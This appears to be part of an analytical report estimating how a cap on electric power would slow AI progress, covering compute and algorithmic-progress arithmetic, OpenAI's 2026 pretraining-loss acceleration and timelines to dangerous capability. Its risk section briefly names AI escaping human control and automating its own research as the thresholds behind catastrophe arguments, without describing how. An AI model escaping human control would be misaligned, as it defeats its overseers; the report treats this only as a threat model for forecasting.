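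The largest training run is less likely to move abroad than other work. It may need 4 GW in 2030, but the UAE's reported chip allowance would support only about 1 GW by then. Canada or a Nordic country could get the chips more easily, but a developer would have to start work on a 4 GW site there by about 2027, and the grid would have to supply it on time. Even if the US had a serious power shortage, a developer could free 4 GW there for a single run by moving enough inference and smaller experiments abroad.

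## What a limit on power would do to AI capability

If smaller sites and foreign sites were not enough, and the power available for AI stopped growing everywhere, better chips and methods would still improve AI models. The pace of improvement would depend mostly on whether researchers could keep finding better methods without more chips to test them on.

### Progress at fixed power

Take a period when training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Multiplying the two gives the growth in effective compute:

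4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times a year

Now hold power fixed. If developers always run the newest chips, compute grows only as fast as chip efficiency, about 1.4-fold a year:

1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year

Each tenfold increase in effective compute tends to bring a similar step in capability, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of annual growth in effective compute. If a limit on power cut that growth from 13.5-fold to 4.2-fold, a tenfold gain would take 19 months instead of 11. Capability would then improve at about 55% of its former pace, which is the ratio of the two logarithms.

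The next table repeats the calculation with more recent estimates. Epoch AI and EPRI put growth in training compute at 4.2-fold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold.

| Case | Compute per year | Effective compute per year | Time for a tenfold gain | Share of former pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
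| No limit | 4.2 times | 14.7 times | 10 months | 100% |
| Power grows 1.3-fold a year | 1.8 times | 6.4 times | 15 months | 69% |
| Fixed power, newest chips throughout | 1.4 times | 4.9 times | 17 months | 59% |
| Fixed power, a fifth of chips replaced each year | 1.25 times | 4.4 times | 19 months | 55% |

The last row is an average over five years. If all of a company's chips were new when its power stopped growing, and it then replaced a fifth of them each year, its compute would grow by only 8% in the first year. Annual growth would rise to 27% in the third year and 40% in the fifth. From then on, its compute would grow as fast as chips improve, although its average chip would be two years behind the newest.

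Slow replacement affects the largest training run less than the company as a whole, because final training runs use a small share of the company's power and can have the newest chips. Replacing everything every year would also cost about $30 billion per gigawatt, compared with $6 billion for replacing a fifth.

Better chips can't make up for fixed power forever. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that chips can become only about 70 times more efficient than today's before they reach their physical limit. A 70-fold increase in compute would have taken developers three years at the old pace of 4.2-fold a year, but would take more than twelve at fixed power.

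### Whether better methods need more compute

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that algorithmic progress stays at 3.5-fold a year whatever happens to compute. Researchers usually find out whether a method works by training models with it, so if the compute for experiments stopped growing, discoveries might slow down.

Whitfill and colleagues built their model on the assumption that they would. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete half of the time, counted in hours of work for a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that this time doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has three parts:

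1. Time horizon depends on effective compute.
2. The rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as old ones accumulate.
3. Experiments and training each keep a constant share of R&D compute.

Compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates over those years. Together with the model, this implies that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

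future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If compute grows half as fast (on a log scale), so does time horizon. A company with fixed power would slow much more than the table shows, because its compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. The logarithm of 1.4 is 23% of the logarithm of 4.2, so progress would fall to 23% of its former pace. Algorithmic progress would slow from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.3-fold, and a tenfold gain in effective compute would take 44 months.

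Whitfill and colleagues studied a slowdown in spending on compute, not a power limit. They used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In that scenario, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half, the delay grows from four years to seven. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

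To test the model, the researchers compared AI models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Tenfold more compute raised the time horizon about 2.8-fold in each family, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log scale, though it flattened slightly for the largest models. When the researchers allowed for that flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

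This test supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress. The historical data can't show that either, because compute, staff and spending all grew steadily over the same years, so any of them could explain a steady rise in time horizon.

*METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months for models released since 2024, twice as fast as before. The growth rate of compute did not double, so the strict proportionality between the two seems to have failed, at least temporarily. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) forecast a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

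Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as experiments. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Applying the same version to fixed power gives about 34% of the old pace. Restoring the old pace would require the research workforce to grow about 15-fold a year. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems that do research might provide the equivalent, if more labor can replace missing experiments.

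Other research on algorithmic progress gives reasons to expect some slowdown. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That rate is well below 3.5-fold, but the study leaves out companies' private methods and everything that happens after pretraining. Its models also used about 50 million times less training compute than Grok 4.

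Patel and Han think better model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping big runs stable and within the limits of memory and bandwidth. A company with fixed power would have less use for that kind of progress. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses a related effect, in which many innovations help more as training runs get larger. In Davidson's invented example, one technique improves efficiency by 10% in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress may therefore come from the growth of compute. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, because AI companies probably remeasure their progress every few months, at close to their current scale.

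Improvements in data may slow less. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that researchers can test many of them by training models on different datasets, which AI could automate.

Algorithmic progress therefore seems likely to slow at fixed power, but by less than the proportional model implies. If it slowed to 2- to 2.5-fold a year, overall progress would run at roughly 40% to 50% of its former pace. This range is a judgment between two extremes, since nobody has observed a frontier developer working for years without more compute.

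### The acceleration of 2026

Recent data from OpenAI look like evidence that progress now depends less on added compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case code written at OpenAI. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

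Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the probability a model typically gives to the correct token used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%. At those rates, loss fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three and a half years.

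Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much of this came from added compute, because the company plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. But OpenAI's reported capacity allows a rough check.

Suppose loss falls by the same amount for every doubling of effective compute. For loss to fall seven times faster, the logarithm of effective compute must also grow seven times faster. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled during 2025, which, with better chips, means about 4.4 times as much compute. That increase would explain the whole acceleration only if effective compute for pretraining had previously grown by 23% a year. Scaling laws usually show smaller improvements from each further doubling, so the logarithm would actually have to grow more than seven times faster.

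However, OpenAI may have had unused room to grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI could also use the chips it had bought during those two years. Its capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which corresponds to about a 19-fold increase in compute. If OpenAI scaled up pretraining by the full 19-fold within a year, the added compute could explain the acceleration, provided that effective compute had previously grown by no more than about 50% a year.

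That makes added compute a plausible explanation for much of the change, though some of the accumulated research must have helped too. If so, the acceleration is a one-time catch-up that a company with fixed power couldn't repeat. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz instead says that compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. In that case, more of the progress would continue under a power limit. The break may also not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

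Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of that gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and credited reasoning models.

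In 2026, loss started to fall faster, but two broad indexes of capability, from METR and Epoch AI, show no matching speed-up, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish site Techkoll. It also reports that the speed-up in loss was less clear at Anthropic, and that METR's estimate of the speed-up at OpenAI ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend. Researchers at METR think that capability also depends on how well a model uses a long series of output tokens to work through a problem, and that this skill can improve separately from loss.

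The years before 2026 are more encouraging for a company short of power. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved greatly with almost no progress in pretraining. But reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI's total compute was growing rapidly while the company scaled it up.

### What a company can reallocate

A company whose total power is fixed can still make its largest training run bigger by taking time or power from something else.

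A company with limited power could train for longer, but to finish by a given date it would have to start earlier, with older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve 4.9-fold a year, as in the fixed-power case with the newest chips, the best length for a run is about 230 days. That gives 2.3 times the compute of a 100-day run but only about 1.3 times the effective compute. If algorithmic progress slowed as much as Whitfill and colleagues' model implies, waiting for better methods would help less, so the best length would rise to about 19 months. A run of that length would give 2.5 times the effective compute of a 100-day run. However, the company would have to go without a new model during that time, and an undetected mistake early in the run could waste much more compute.

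Serving fewer users could free a lot more power. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference, while final training runs probably took around 5% of the total, averaged over the year. Cutting inference by 40% would free another 20% of the total, enough to raise the share for final training runs to 25%, a fivefold increase. If power were fixed and only chips improved, the largest run would fall behind the old trend by a factor of about three each year, so a fivefold increase would keep it on trend for about a year and a half.

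Cutting inference reduces revenue. For a company with 1.9 GW, a 40% cut to inference frees 0.38 GW. If each gigawatt brings in $20 billion a year, roughly in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic, the company gives up $7.6 billion a year. It would also lose customers to competitors that kept serving them. More efficient chips would restore its earlier level of service in about 18 months, but demand would probably have grown by then. Companies seem willing to make smaller sacrifices. OpenAI halted its Sora video project to free compute for its next model and gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney, according to gentic.news.

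The company could instead run fewer experiments, which would not reduce revenue at first. Moving the same 20% of total compute from experiments to final runs would cut experiments by 44%. In Whitfill and colleagues' basic model, using an estimate they cite for how strongly algorithms respond to research inputs, the company's methods would eventually be about 43% less efficient than without the move. Even so, the fivefold larger run would have almost three times as much effective compute.

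If this calculation were right, companies should already be moving compute from experiments to training, since nothing stops them today. Either they value experiments more highly than the calculation assumes, or much of the work counted as experiments, such as generating training data and testing reinforcement learning, is necessary for a release. In the second case, cutting that work would do more harm than the formula suggests.

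Each of these changes gives a one-time increase in the size of the largest run. After a company has moved its spare power into training, growth falls back to the rate that better chips and methods provide.

### What this means for catastrophic risk

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe usually depend on AI reaching a certain level of capability, such as the ability to do AI research without people or to escape human control. The table shows how long AI would take to reach that level at fixed power, counting from when power stops growing.

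| Time needed at the old pace | If algorithmic progress continues (59%) | If it slows with compute (23%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 years | 5.1 years | 13 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 years | 21 years |

If used well, several more years could be very valuable to researchers who study how to control AI systems and to governments that need time to write and enforce rules. But power limits would also slow some safety research, since that needs chips too.

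A power limit also differs from a deliberate slowdown. Pachocki has proposed that developers set common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. An electricity shortage would instead ease when someone built enough power plants, whether or not the safety research was finished. If developers had spent the shortage improving their methods, they might then increase compute very quickly and see a jump in capability like the one gw describes at OpenAI.

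Better methods would also put dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller developers. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 43-fold in three years. A training run that needs 4 GW with today's methods would then need less than 100 MW, which many existing sites could supply. Fixed power would slow the leading developers, but others could still reach capabilities the leaders already had.

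The danger would disappear only if capability stalled below the dangerous level. Fixed power alone can't ensure that, because effective compute nearly doubles each year even in the proportional model.

Many forecasts also have AI reaching the dangerous level too early for a power limit to matter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Much of the power for 2027 is already running or under construction. The signs of slower growth at the largest sites concern 2028, and most of the grid and turbine shortages would limit growth only after that.

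Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI doing research. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. If that whole speed-up comes from better algorithms and would continue without more compute, progress at fixed power would still be about 1.3 times as fast as the historical pace. AI's contribution would then more than make up for the lack of additional power.

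That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, recently offered a simpler explanation, that Anthropic may just have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If this explanation is right, the acceleration depends more on computing than on automated research, and a power limit would reduce it more.

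Forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a model, listed in METR's *Notes*, that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. The same month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay progress further, not counting any help from AI.

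If Kwa's date is closer to correct, power could matter a great deal. A halt in power growth at the start of 2029, three years before AI would otherwise have automated its own research, would delay that milestone to early 2034 if algorithmic progress held up, or to the early 2040s if it slowed in proportion to compute. The milestone would arrive sooner than either date if AI research began to speed itself up in the meantime.
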